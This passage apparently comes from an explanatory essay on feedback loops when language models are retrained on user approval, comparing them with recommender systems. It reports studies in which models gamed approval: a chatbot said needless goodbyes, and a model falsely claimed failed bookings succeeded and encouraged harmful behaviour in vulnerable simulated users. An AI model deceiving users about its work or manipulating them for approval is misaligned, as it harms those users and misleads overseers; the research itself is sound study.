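An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user approval better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts.

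| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from live users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand, so the largest gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Each version answered about a million prompts. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent range from under 1 percent to 19 percent.

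In the training data, people often added a heart as they left a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the version with the strongest reward for hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who weren't leaving. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Han and colleagues report only one round of this training. If Meta had retrained the reward model on conversations with the new chatbot, the logs would have contained many unwanted goodbyes that received no hearts, which could have corrected the mistake. But they would also have contained fewer follow-up questions, and so less evidence that people valued them, which is the same problem video B had.

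### Four differences from a recommender

The table compares the two kinds of system. The last column gives judgements based on how the systems work, and the evidence for them varies.

| | Recommender | Language model | Likely effect on amplification in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Existing items | Newly written text | Stronger |
| What a response changes | Embeddings for one user and item, plus some shared weights | Mostly weights that all users share | Weaker for one person's quirks, stronger for common biases |
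| Typical feedback | Clicks and viewing time | Ratings, replies and accepted edits | Weaker if users can check the result |
| Feedback per update | Minutes or hours of clicks | From a few dozen attempts to billions of tokens | Weaker when there is more of it |

A recommender can only promote a misleading headline that someone has already written, but a language model can write whatever gets the most approval, including things nobody would have thought to put in a catalogue. Composer's broken tool calls and the Meta chatbot's goodbyes are real examples.

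A simulation produced more serious problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They trained it over several rounds, each time using conversations with the latest version. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. Training soon led it to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

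The simulated users rated replies by fixed rules, so the model got better at exploiting an unchanging weakness. This is the kind of reward for influencing users that Krueger and colleagues studied in recommenders. The result doesn't show that the users changed, or that more frequent updates would have made the behaviour worse.

Text generation is also usually somewhat random, which should weaken amplification. A recommender can stop showing a video entirely and so get no more data on it, but a language model still occasionally produces kinds of replies that training has made less likely. The company therefore gets some feedback on them without deliberately exploring. This may not be enough, since Composer's edits kept falling until engineers stepped in.

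The second difference is that a thumbs-up for one reply adjusts the weights used for everybody. One person's odd tastes have little effect among millions of ratings, but a weakness many people share can change the model for everyone. At the time of the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT had one default personality for 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A model can learn to target individuals even when all users share the same weights. Williams and colleagues found this in simulated therapy conversations where only 2 percent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because the conversations included background on each user, which portrayed the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real people may be harder to identify,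 but the result means that an average over all users can look fine while a small group gets much worse treatment.

### When approval is a poor guide

The kind of feedback matters as much as the amount. Users can test code, and whether it works doesn't depend on whether the model predicted they would accept it. In Hardt's terms, the feedback coefficient should therefore be lower for working code than for a video that does well because of its prominent position. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published a measurement. Programmers might also get used to a model's style and accept more of its code, which would raise the coefficient.

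Users can also be polite about failures. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this over an unusually large number of updates. Small language models worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. The study included 127 runs, the longest of which lasted a year.

In the shopping tasks, one judge relied on the user's reaction and counted polite thanks as success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A second judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of a judge that knew the true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work, even though most of the accepted attempts were still good. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few accepted attempts.

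In the customer-service tasks, customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The careful judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the model. Reading feedback more accurately can't fix this, because the customers didn't know that those attempts had failed.

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their accepted attempts tended to have worse final results (rank correlation −0.81). So errors in the feedback can do lasting damage when a model trains on its own past behaviour. In every run with training, the model trained nightly, so the study doesn't test whether hourly or weekly training would have changed the outcome.

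These small models had at most 30 new attempts to learn from each night, although they also trained again on recent examples. Composer learns from billions of tokens per update. A larger batch averages out chance variation, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches because the signal is noisy. That should protect a language model from the kind of chance result that sank video B after ten impressions.

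A large batch doesn't remove a bias that many users share. Meta's reward model was trained on 100,000 messages with hearts and still encouraged unnecessary goodbyes. Users also give hearts so rarely that collecting 100,000 takes about 100 million messages. Unless it has enormous traffic, a company that relies on ratings may therefore have to wait longer between updates than one that trains on accepted code.

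### Why Cursor wants short intervals

Cursor's engineers see fast updates as a safeguard. They want each version to train on reactions to its own behaviour, and they warn that training on an older version's data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In a hypothetical example, clarifying questions help on one task in ten, but the current model asks them on only one in fifty, and users reward it for asking. If the company trained on this model's logs for a month, it could keep making the questions more common, because the logs contain no reactions to a model that asks too many. If it released a new model every five hours, it would soon see users losing patience in the new logs.

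This is a serious argument against assuming that faster retraining makes amplification worse, but it depends on a reward that falls when people lose patience. Composer's reward didn't fall, and the loop kept increasing the number of questions. Longer waits also did better in simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues when a model strongly influenced its own data. Cursor has published no comparison of retraining intervals that would settle the question for its own models.

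### How far the analogy goes

Some researchers who train language models on user feedback compare their work to recommender systems. Han and colleagues say that recommenders inspired their method, and they cite Monolith as part of that tradition. Williams and colleagues note that companies already deploy and retrain recommenders repeatedly, and they expect similar commercial incentives to shape language models. With both recommenders and language models, a company trains on reactions to an earlier version's output, then often judges the new version by the same kind of reaction.

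One argument against the analogy is that the strongest evidence on recommenders concerns items that disappear, like the restaurants in the simulation by Weng and colleagues, and text has no close equivalent. Another is that click predictors usually have fewer restraints than language models. Language-model companies combine user approval with other rewards, and Meta penalised its chatbot for moving too far from the original model.

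Data from outside the loop can also keep a language model from drifting away from real text. Hardt analyses a model that repeatedly trains on a mixture of real text and text from its previous version. Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real text by the share of model-written text in the mixture, so the gap shrinks toward zero even if only a small part of the mixture is real.

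The model approaches the real text much more slowly if the company keeps old data. Suppose each new batch is 90 percent model-written and the company adds it to a pool that keeps everything. Each new batch is then a smaller part of the total. If the first pool was the size of one batch, closing 90 percent of the gap between the model and the real text would take more than ten billion rounds, compared with 22 if the company discarded the old data. Hardt's result also assumes that the model imitates all the text it gets. It doesn't cover training in which users' ratings decide which replies to reinforce, which can keep pulling the model towards whatever people approve of.

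The comparison is therefore more useful for designing tests than for predicting effect sizes. A company could test a language model like a recommender, with a frozen control, separate training logs and different update intervals. None of the live tests at Cursor, OpenAI or Meta used this design.

### Adapting to a user without retraining

Such a test would also have to control the model's context, the text it receives before each reply. Like a recommender with live inputs, a language model can adapt to a user while its weights stay the same. If a user asks for shorter answers, the request stays in the context, and later answers can be shorter too. A product with memory can save the request and add it to the context of new conversations.

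*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) explains that a model may use feedback in its context to improve an answer, but it doesn't retain the improvement once the feedback is gone. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to make such improvements last. The method shows the model the user's follow-up message, works out how the model would have answered with that hindsight, and trains the weights towards the better answer. On a collection of real conversations, this improved how well models followed instructions without harming their other abilities.

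If someone's chatbot has become more flattering over several months, memory may be the cause. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Users can check by asking the chatbot the same questions in new conversations, with memory on and with memory off. If only the answers with memory have become more flattering, the weights are probably not the cause. If both have, the company may have changed the weights or the system prompt, which OpenAI changed within hours on that Sunday night, and users usually can't tell which.
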